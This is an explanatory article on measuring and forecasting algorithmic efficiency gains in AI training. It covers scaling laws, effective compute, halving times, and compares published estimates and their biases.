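# Forecasting algorithmic efficiency gains in AI to 2050: steady progress and breakthroughs

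## What an algorithmic efficiency forecast measures

Modern AI systems such as chatbots are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A developer sets the parameters by training, in which a computer repeatedly runs the model on examples, compares its output with the right answer and slightly corrects the parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. When researchers find a better network design or training procedure, a developer can reach the same performance with fewer FLOP, or higher performance with the same number. A forecast of algorithmic efficiency to 2050 estimates how large the saving in FLOP will be by then.

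Most forecasters use the word "algorithmic" a little loosely, counting better data and training techniques along with better algorithms. The page *AI software progress* from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, also counts all three.

### Scaling laws and the shift in the curve

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, and their training compute is easy to approximate. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts it at about six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens therefore uses 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives Epoch AI's estimates of 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2.1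 × 10²⁵ for its GPT-4, an increase of about 4 orders of magnitude (OOM), where one OOM is a factor of ten.

Kaplan and colleagues found that training compute predicts performance remarkably well. Their yardstick was pretraining loss, which is a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For Transformers, the network design behind most current language models, loss fell along a power law:

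L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is training compute and C₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute (one OOM) multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Doubling compute reduces the loss by about 3%.

This is a regularity in data, and extrapolating it far beyond the range of the experiments is unreliable. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a term for this, L = L∞ + kC^−α, where L∞ is a floor that the loss can't fall below however much compute is used. It treats the law as a local model rather than a universal theorem.

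Better methods move the curve by getting more performance from the same amount of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model named Chinchilla on the same compute budget as the company's earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times as much data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

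On a graph with compute on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, an algorithmic improvement shifts the curve to the left. The shift can also be described vertically, as extra performance at the same compute, but five points on one test aren't comparable to five points on another. Measuring the shift horizontally, in FLOP, gives a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sets out a way to do this. Researchers measure the performance of a model with training compute C, first without the improvement and then with it. They then estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the better result. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain.

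One of their cases was Toolformer, a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outscored GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had been trained with about 20 times as much compute, so the compute-equivalent gain on those tests was more than 20-fold. On a set of question-answering tests, the larger model that Toolformer beat had been trained with only about 7 times as much compute, so those results support only a gain of more than 7-fold. A compute-equivalent gain is always specific to a test and a family of models.

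### Effective compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, combined the two sources of progress in one quantity. They asked how much compute a developer would need to reach the models of 2018 by scaling up the methods of 2012, with nothing more clever than extra size, extra data and some tuning. The answer is the effective compute of the 2018 models:

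E = A × C

C is training compute and A is the algorithmic efficiency gain since a stated base year, in which A equals 1.

Suppose a company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026 it uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, along with new methods that need only a third as many operations for any given result. C and A have both tripled, so effective compute has grown ninefold to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is what the company would have needed to build the 2026 model with its old methods. On a log scale the two gains add, so two triplings of 0.477 OOM each make 0.954 OOM.

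In practice nobody observes A directly, so it has to be inferred from performance and compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a natural way for a company to do this. The company uses the 2025 scaling curve to find how much compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match the 2026 model's performance, then divides that by the compute the 2026 model actually used. In his example, which uses invented numbers, the result is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.

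Hernandez and Brown estimated that between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency grew 25-fold. Together, these imply a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They rightly called this speculative, since the 25-fold figure came from a single task, image recognition.

The formula also uses a single value of A, which makes sense only if the old and new curves run parallel, so that the saving is the same for small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced, and found a 7.9-fold saving at an easy loss target and a 29-fold saving at a harder one. Strictly speaking, A depends on C, so the simple product is most reliable over a narrow range of compute.

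### Halving times and yearly rates

Some researchers give the speed of progress as a halving time, which is how long the compute needed for a fixed level of performance takes to fall by half. Others give a yearly multiple. If the halving time is h months, efficiency doubles 12/h times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/h) per year. Since the base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.301, this is a gain of 12 × 0.301 / h, or about 3.61/h, orders of magnitude (OOM) per year.

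| Halving time | Gain per year | OOM per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.83× | 0.45 | about 33,000× |
| 16 months | 1.68× | 0.23 | about 180× |
| 24 months | 1.41× | 0.15 | 32× |
| 36 months | 1.26× | 0.10 | about 10× |

In a 2024 study for Epoch AI, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gave a central estimate of eight months for the halving time in language models. Hernandez and Brown's figure for image classifiers is sixteen months. A tenfold gain per year, or 1 OOM, is equivalent to a halving time of 3.6 months.

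### Chips and spending

A forecaster has to keep the factors that determine training compute out of A. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two steps, in which hardware converts dollars into operations and algorithms convert operations into performance. An algorithmic forecast covers only the second step.

Current figures illustrate the first link. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× per year, the cost of training 3.5× per year, and chip performance per dollar 1.49× per year. The product of the last two is 5.2, so higher spending and better chips account for essentially all the growth in C, and algorithmic gains are in addition to that growth.

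The price of training a model depends on hardware as well as algorithmic efficiency. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, discusses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It cost $73 to train, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 GPT-2 cost seven years earlier. He roughly guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for 6× of this fall, better learning algorithms for 5×, more skilful use of the hardware for 2.5× and better data for 8×. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations, by a combined 40×. On these figures, the number of operations halved about every 16 months, while the price halved about every 9.

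Byrnes also warns about counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the share of the chips' capacity in use drops from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. They may well count this as a 1.5× algorithmic improvement, but an outsider who assumed 60% use for the new chips has already included that gain in C.

### Frontier gain and catch-up gain

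Pilz and colleagues separate two consequences of better efficiency: a fixed budget achieves higher performance, and a fixed level of performance needs a smaller budget. For forecasting, the corresponding quantities are frontier gain, which lets the strongest models perform better, and catch-up gain, which reduces the budget needed to reproduce an existing capability. If scaling curves only shifted sideways in parallel, both gains would equal A and the distinction would hardly matter.

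Efficiency gains for developers catching up differ from gains at the frontier, partly because followers can learn from leaders. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Anson Ho, in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities with 3% of the compute, a roughly thirtyfold reduction for anyone catching up. Distillation helps the leader much less, because a developer whose best model used 10²⁵ FLOP cannot distil that model into a better one with another 10²⁵ FLOP.

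Catch-up gain is also easier to measure than frontier gain, because it requires only a list of models with their dates, scores and training compute. Measuring frontier gain means estimating how old methods would have performed at a scale nobody tried. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in its data, while shared algorithmic progress contributed a factor of 7.5. It finds the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier.

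So a forecast of when a new capability will first appear should not simply borrow a catch-up rate. The borrowed rate could be too fast or too slow. Hernandez and Brown suspected it would be too slow, because the biggest savings may come before a capability exists, when there is no earlier model to compare with.

### Two meanings of "breakthrough"

Their example was the board game Go. DQN was a 2013 system that learned to play video games. Scaling it up to match AlphaGo, the program that later mastered Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times the compute or more. For a brute-force search through possible moves, the multiple would be so large that it may not mean much.

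People use "breakthrough" for both ends of that range. Sometimes they mean a large efficiency gain, such as a method that cuts the compute for a task by a factor of ten, and sometimes they mean a method that makes an infeasible task feasible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction, noting that algorithmic advances improve efficiency and can also enable qualitatively new capabilities.

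A tenfold breakthrough in algorithmic efficiency adds one order of magnitude to A in E = A × C. That equals about 2.2 years of ordinary progress if the halving time is 8 months, or ten years if it is 36 months. To include breakthroughs, a forecaster needs to know how often they occur and how large they tend to be.

A change in feasibility cannot be expressed as a ratio C′/C. Suppose the old method follows a scaling law with a loss floor of 2.0, and the task requires a loss of 1.9. No value of C′ solves the equation, so the ratio does not exist, and any number a forecaster enters for it is made up. It is better to model the change as an event with some probability of happening each year, and to estimate separately how much compute the task will need once it has happened. Until then, extra effective compute does not make the task feasible, so averaging the cases before and after the event into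 a slightly faster trend would be wrong for both.

It isn't always clear which kind of advance a new method is. Byrnes puts reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, among the changes that can't really be quantified as efficiency, while Ho lists an estimate that early reasoning models were worth roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on science and mathematics benchmarks. Both can be right, because one can calculate how much scale a new method replaces on a test where older models improve steadily with scale, but not on a task where they fail at every size.

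### The choices a forecaster has to make

A forecast of algorithmic efficiency depends on how performance is measured. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which is pretraining loss on a different scale. But models can improve in ways that pretraining loss doesn't measure. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) examined open-weight reasoning models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Among models with equal perplexity before later training, scores rose about half as fast as the overall frontier for open-weight reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A forecast based on loss alone would miss that improvement. One based on benchmarks would include it, but would also include any gains from tuning models to the tests.

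The base year matters because it sets the reference methods. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can display exponential progress relative to one reference algorithm and none relative to another.

A forecast also depends heavily on which estimate of the past rate of efficiency gains it uses. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3× to 60× per year. Ho notes an argument that the 2020 biological anchors report underestimated this rate, and that its median date for human-level AI, around 2050, may therefore have been more than a decade too late.

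No such rate can continue forever, so the forecast also needs a ceiling on how much algorithms could ever reduce the compute needed for a given capability. At 60× per year, ten years of progress would shrink GPT-4's training run to about 35 million FLOP, which is less than one operation for each of GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters.

A forecaster must also decide whether progress depends on time alone or on research inputs, which include researchers, compute for experiments and, increasingly, automated labour. Hernandez and Brown quote a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up the historical doubling rate of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If algorithmic progress is similar, a steady past rate may reflect rapidly growing research effort, and progress would slow if that effort stopped growing.

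Finally, a forecaster who adds an allowance for breakthroughs can easily count some of them twice, because the past trend already includes some. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the Transformer was worth almost two years of ordinary progress, and that gain is included in the data behind their 8-month halving time. A forecaster who extends that trend has already assumed that advances like the Transformer will keep arriving about as often as before, and should add only breakthroughs that are larger or more frequent than those in the record.

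## Measuring the past rate of gain

The 8-month halving time is one estimate of how fast A has grown. Published estimates range from under 2× to about 60× per year, or about 0.2 to 1.8 OOM. Some researchers retrain old and new models to the same score and count the operations. Others fit an equation to hundreds of published results, look for the model that used the least compute at each level of capability, or merge many benchmarks into one score and compare it with compute. The estimates differ partly because these methods don't all measure the same thing and partly because of noise.

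### Algorithms before the deep learning boom

Researchers compared algorithmic gains with hardware gains before large language models existed. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected evidence from game playing, physics simulation, factoring, machine learning and two kinds of problem solver. Where she could, she subtracted a rough estimate of the contribution of faster computers from the total improvement. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo rating points per year over four decades, and Go programs gained about one stone (a unit of handicap) per year over three decades. In both games, hardware seemed to account for about half of the improvement.

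Rates of gain outside games varied widely. Some solvers for mixed integer programming, a common type of optimisation problem, roughly doubled in speed each year. Solvers for Boolean satisfiability, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, improved by only 5–15% per year in competitions.

Overall, Grace put the gains from algorithms at 50–100% of the gains from hardware. If computers double in speed every two years, hardware gains 0.15 OOM per year, so algorithms gain 0.08–0.15 OOM per year. She thought readers should treat such figures as optimistic, because people tend to write about algorithms that have improved quickly. For satisfiability, for example, surveys with test problems chosen after the fact found much faster progress than the competitions did.

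Hernandez and Brown later extended the data on mixed integer programming and found that solver speed doubled every 13 months over 21 years. The benchmark came from the head of a company that sells these solvers, so he had an incentive to show rapid progress.

### Retraining to a fixed target

Hernandez and Brown's own result, for image recognition, comes from actual training runs. Their baseline was AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Their version included the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained later networks from scratch, mostly with public code and standard settings, and calculated the FLOP each needed to match that accuracy. To do this, they multiplied the FLOP per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the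 number of passes.

By 2019, the network EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many FLOP per pass, so it used 44 times less compute. This gives the 16-month halving time. The two factors didn't always improve together. GoogLeNet, an earlier network, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet but about 2.6 times as many FLOP per pass, so it used only 4.3 times less compute.

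Retraining avoids having to guess how much compute the old method would have needed. Every network also learned from the same photographs, so differences in data don't distort the comparison, but the result leaves out any gain from better data.

The result still depends on details of the experiment. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If Hernandez and Brown had counted only those 62, the saving would have been 30× instead of 44×, and the halving time would have been less than two months longer. The learning rate, which controls the size of each correction to the parameters, mattered more. Lowering it smoothly rather than in sudden steps often raised the measured efficiency of the later networks by 2–4×, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. At a halving time of 16 months, a fourfold difference equals 32 months of progress.

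The choice of target may matter even more. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), calculated that this method could give rates that differ about tenfold between easy and hard targets. An old network can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so newer methods seem to save little, but it may need an enormous amount to reach a hard one. Hernandez and Brown tried a harder target, the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50, and found a 17-month halving time. That is reassuring, but two targets on one set of photographs are a weak test.

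They found faster progress on other tasks. The Transformer matched a 2014 translation system three years later with 61 times less compute, a halving time of six months. A Go program became 8 times more efficient in a year, and a system that played the video game Dota became 5 times more efficient in two months. However, each game result came mostly from a single research group over a short period, so these results are weak evidence about the pace of a whole field.

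### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

Retraining today's largest language models to a range of targets would be extremely expensive. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, instead used results that other researchers had already published, along with some evaluations of their own. They fitted this equation:

L = (K₁ / N^α) × e^(−at) + (K₂ / D^β) × e^(−bt)

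L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data and t is the number of years since a reference date. The other letters are constants that the fit has to find. The first term is the error from having too small a model, and the second is the error from having too little data. (The full equation also has a floor, which they usually left out because their data couldn't pin it down. Including it made little difference to the halving time.)

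Without the exponential factors, this is an ordinary scaling law for a fixed method. The exponentials reduce the loss over time even if N and D stay the same. Comparing models of different sizes from the same year shows how much scale helps, which determines α and β. The values of a and b reflect how much newer methods help, and they come from comparing models of similar size from different years.

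One year of progress multiplies the second term by e^(−b). A developer could get the same reduction with the old methods by using e^(b/β) times as much data. By the same reasoning, a year of progress is worth e^(a/α) times as many parameters. Training compute is about 6ND, so the two gains multiply:

yearly gain in A = e^(a/α + b/β)

Suppose, hypothetically, that better methods halve the parameters needed every 24 months and the data needed every 12 months. After 24 months, a developer needs half the parameters and a quarter of the data, and therefore an eighth of the compute. The compute needed halves three times in 24 months, or once every 8 months.

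The researchers gathered over 400 language models and used the roughly 231 that had enough information, dating from 2012 to 2023. The loss figures came from three standard collections of text, two of them drawn from Wikipedia. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and checked how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, and the ten best versions together gave a median of 7.8 months. The published version of the paper gives about 8 months, with a 90% confidence interval of around 2 to 22 months. That interval is equivalent to a gain of 1.5× to 64× per year, or 0.16 to 1.8 OOM.

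The interval is this wide largely because newer models also tend to be bigger, which makes the effects of time and scale hard to separate. The central estimate also implies a saving of 22,000× between 2014 and 2023, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found no saving as large as 10,000× between actual models in their data. They point out that such a saving shouldn't be expected in the data because early researchers rarely trained very large models, and that some improvements may save more at larger scales.

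They also checked whether progress had sped up. It was clearly faster after the start of 2017 than before, but the difference was usually slight for other cutoff years between 2016 and 2020. Their data can't rule out a modest acceleration or slowdown.

A more serious problem is that the equation treats all developers in a given year as having equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this can bias the estimate. Suppose one company's algorithms are so good that it can release the best model after training on a modest amount of data, so it doesn't collect more. Its rival has worse algorithms and uses far more data to keep up. Across the two companies, extra data seems to help very little, so the fitted β is too small. The estimated yearly gain from better use of data depends on b/β, so it is too large.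 If companies with better algorithms also tend to use more data, the estimated gain is too small.

Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% per year. A correlation of −0.5 between algorithmic quality and dataset size produced an estimate of 93%, and a correlation of +0.5 produced 16.5%. The actual fit may well be an overestimate caused by a negative correlation. Controlled experiments that hold the method fixed give a β of about 0.37, while the fit to published models gives about 0.04. As a first pass, Whitfill suggests the estimate overstates the rate of progress about ninefold.

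That would reduce 0.45 OOM per year to 0.05, or about 12% per year. The full correction seems too large, because it would mean that language model algorithms improved several times more slowly than image classifiers did in Hernandez and Brown's training runs, which don't rely on a fitted β. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also offer another explanation for their low β, the scale of the models in their dataset. But the 2-to-22-month interval doesn't account for the possible bias, so the real uncertainty is wider.

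The same approach gives a similar rate for images. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a scaling law to about a hundred vision models, and Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reports the resulting halving time as nine months. The 95% confidence interval is 4 to 25 months, which includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

### Finding the cheapest model at each level

Neither of these methods covers the period after 2023, when developers began to put much more effort into post-training (training done after pretraining). Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025. It measures capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and takes training compute from Epoch AI's database, using only estimates labeled "confident" or "likely".

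Scher set thresholds at every five points on the index. For each threshold, he kept only the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. For instance, 22 models scored 40 or more, and six of them set or lowered the minimum compute between January and September 2025. The line through those six falls by 1.22 OOM per year, or about 16×.

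The median slope across all thresholds was 1.21 OOM per year, again about 16×. Scher also took an average weighted toward the thresholds he trusted more, and got 1.76 OOM per year, or 57×. These two figures are the ends of his estimate for catch-up gain, 16× to 60× per year.

The higher figure depends heavily on one threshold. At 45 points, the slope was 4.48 OOM per year, a 30,000-fold annual reduction in compute. Leaving out that threshold reduces the weighted average from 57× to about 25×. The 45-point trend line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same threshold with much less, by Epoch AI's estimate. As Scher says, nobody made an order of magnitude of algorithmic progress in that week. OpenAI's o1 might have been a lower-compute starting point, but he had no good estimate of its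 compute. The slope stays very steep even without Grok 3, so that model isn't the only problem. The median is much less sensitive to such extreme slopes.

The choice of models can exaggerate progress in other ways:

- GPT-4 scored 21.5, and was the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points. Weaker and cheaper models had probably passed some of the lower thresholds already, but Scher lacked either their scores or their compute. The lines for those thresholds may therefore start too high.
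- Picking the cheapest model at each level also tends to pick models whose compute someone has underestimated. An early version of the analysis gave about 200× per year because of a few wrong entries in the database.

Distillation probably accounts for some of the rest. The compute figure for a distilled model leaves out the compute used for the larger model it learned from, so the distilled model can look extremely efficient. Scher rightly counts gains from distillation as catch-up gains.

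Post-training also complicates the comparison, because it raises a model's score but most of the compute figures cover only pretraining. Scher guesses that post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for the great majority of these models, with exceptions such as Grok 4. He also used each reasoning model's score at its highest effort setting, which makes the model use more compute when it runs. That extra compute can substitute for training compute.

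Two Qwen models show how these effects combine. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with one-eleventh of the training compute (7.8 × 10²³ FLOP versus 8.6 × 10²⁴). But it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model, and probably cost more to run. Longer answers don't explain the whole saving in training compute, because the two models were also close in capability before post-training.

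Taking other studies into account, Scher estimates an overall rate of 20× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. One commenter who called the method unreliable still expected a fall of about 13× in a year at one capability level. The commenter also thought that benchmark results overstate true catch-up, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks.

### Combining benchmarks into one score

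Benchmarks go out of date quickly because current models all score near 100% on tests suited to old models. Harder tests don't solve the problem, since old models all score near zero on them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead places models and benchmarks on a single scale. It assigns each model a number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty. It assumes that a model scores 50% when the two are equal, and that the score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. The numbers are chosen to best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach.

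To estimate algorithmic progress, they related capability to training compute C:

capability = k × ln C + q

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and q is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, each a family of four models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Within a family q stays the same, so any difference in capability comes from compute. The average k was 0.168. This value was then used to calculate q for every other model. Among the most capable models of the time, q rose by 0.297 per year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×, per year.

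This estimate comes closer to measuring frontier gain than Scher's because k describes how far an existing recipe improves with more compute. The researchers also left out the distilled models they could identify, but developers often don't disclose distillation.

The weak point is k, which was estimated from only twelve models and appears in an exponent. By the researchers' measure, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. With the average k, a developer using a fixed recipe would need about 520 times as much compute to cover that gap. With the k from LLaMA 2 (0.20) it would be about 190 times, and with the k from LLaMA 3.1 (0.12) about 6,300 times. The estimated yearly gain also varies, from 4× with LLaMA 2 to 20× with LLaMA 3.1, and the full range is 1× to 50×. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that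 k is the same at every scale, which they didn't have enough data to test.

The estimate rose to 9× per year, with a range of 3× to 40×, when it was based on the models with the highest q at each date instead of the most capable models. This figure measures progress among the most efficient developers, who didn't always have the most capable model.

Ho, Denain and colleagues also tried the cheapest-model method, which gave a median of about 10× per year and a range of 2× to 400×. They considered this less reliable than their main result. Scher disagrees, because the cheapest-model method draws on more models than the twelve that determine k. Twelve is a fair criticism of the estimate of k, but the larger total doesn't help the cheapest-model method much, since only a handful of models determine each line.

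### Broader guesses and newer estimates

Some researchers have estimated the overall rate by judgement instead of relying on one calculation. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that algorithmic progress was worth about 4.5× per year on practical tasks such as autonomous software engineering. He based this on a rough comparison of how much extra compute helps with the progress he attributed to algorithms. He also guessed that progress on pretraining loss alone had fallen somewhat below 3× per year, because developers had shifted attention to post-training and to data that helps with practical tasks more than it reduces loss.

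Anson Ho gave a higher figure in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). His best guess is 10× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, counting all training compute, including post-training. He describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy", but thinks rapid progress is likely because several methods point to it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects. Based on how MMLU scores rise with compute, he estimates that this improvement amounts to 2–5× per year. Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, which runs to September 2026, contains no later study devoted to estimating this rate.

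The most recent figure, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), is lower, at 2.5× per year with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli wanted to know how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, so his main evidence concerns the compute needed to run a model, not the compute needed to train it. The falling prices of open-weight models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, suggest a gain of 3.2× per year at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. He combined this with three estimates of training efficiency, including the language and vision studies that found halving times of eight and nine months. His lower figure therefore does not show that training progress slowed in 2026.

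### Comparing the estimates

| Source | What it measures | OOM per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | Six areas of computing, up to 2013 | 0.08–0.15 | not given |
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 0.23 | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, fitted scaling law | 0.40 | 0.14–0.90 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 0.45 | 0.16–1.8 |
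| Greenblatt | Practical tasks, 2023–2025 (a guess) | 0.65 | not given |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined score, most capable models | 0.78 | 0–1.7 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined score, most efficient models | 0.95 | 0.48–1.6 |
| Scher | Catch-up on benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 1.2–1.8 | 0.3–2.3 |
| Anson Ho | All training, 2026 (a guess) | 1.0 | 0.3–1.7 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute to run a model | 0.40 | 0.18–0.88 |

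The range for Scher is the 80% interval around his overall estimate of 20× per year. The others are confidence intervals, ranges across different fits or personal judgements, so their widths aren't strictly comparable.

Some of the differences arise because the researchers asked different questions. The estimate of 0.45 is based on pretraining loss, which misses most of the benefit of post-training, so it should be lower than estimates based on benchmarks or practical tasks. Scher's estimate should be higher than the combined-score estimates because it measures catch-up, which includes distillation. Hernandez and Brown kept the training data fixed, which removes a source of gain that the language model studies include.

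Other differences are mostly noise. Scher's 1.2 and 1.8 come from the same models and differ only in how he averaged the slopes. The 4× and 20× from different LLaMA families are estimates of the same quantity. The table also doesn't establish that progress sped up after 2023. The later estimates are higher, but they count gains from post-training that the earlier ones leave out, and the interval around 0.45 is wide enough to include every central estimate above it.

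The agreement between the recent studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them take their compute figures from Epoch AI, and Anson Ho worked on two of the studies that inform his own guess. The most relevant estimates for forecasting when new capabilities will first appear are the 0.78 from the combined score and Ho's 1.0, but both are consistent with a rate half as fast.

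## Finding out where the measured gains came from

Extending a past rate of gain assumes that its causes will continue, and some can't. Correcting a mistake in how developers size their models saves compute only once. An improvement that saves more in larger training runs stops gaining value if the runs stop growing. Better filtering of web text helps only while there is good text left to find. A forecaster who knows how much each cause contributed can judge separately whether each will continue.

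The total also looks too large for algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that at his best guess of a 10× efficiency gain per year, the methods behind the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different. He thinks much better data explains part of the gain, and a few improvements that save more compute as training runs get larger explain another part.

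### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold saving in compute implied by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' trend for language models up to 2023. They began with ablations on a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they replaced one component with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could achieve.

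| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation, not after | 1.87× |
| Replacing SGD with AdamW, which adapts the size of each correction | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer mathematical function inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Different schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05× |

Multiplying these figures overstates the combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer, similar to the 2017 original, by reversing four later changes at once. Multiplying the gains from separate ablations gave an expected efficiency gain of 3.55× for the modern version, but they measured only 1.33×, or 2.7× when they compared individual training curves instead of fitted ones. They compare this to testing a modern car with a Ford Model T engine. The car might run far worse than a Model T did,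 because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines had improved.

The same thing happened when they compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM. The gain expected from the separate figures was 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. Published estimates for improvements they didn't test are perhaps 3× for better data, 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2× for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9× gives about 76×, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

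Another set of small experiments found modest gains. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) describes tests by his University of Chicago team on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Combining LayerNorm (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range), rotary encoding and FlashAttention (which reduces the time chips spend moving data) gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5×. Because FlashAttention doesn't reduce the number of operations, part of this gain may reflect better use of hardware rather than a higher A.

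### Gains that grow with compute

A change that saves little in a tiny model could save far more in a large one. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can look back at the earlier tokens directly. After subtracting a floor of 1.9, they found that the loss of each design fell along a power law:

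L − 1.9 = K × C^−α

K is a constant for each design. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with compute C. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to C grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in C multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

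The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one. The smaller changes since 2017 therefore seem to save about the same proportion of compute at any scale, at least within the range tested.

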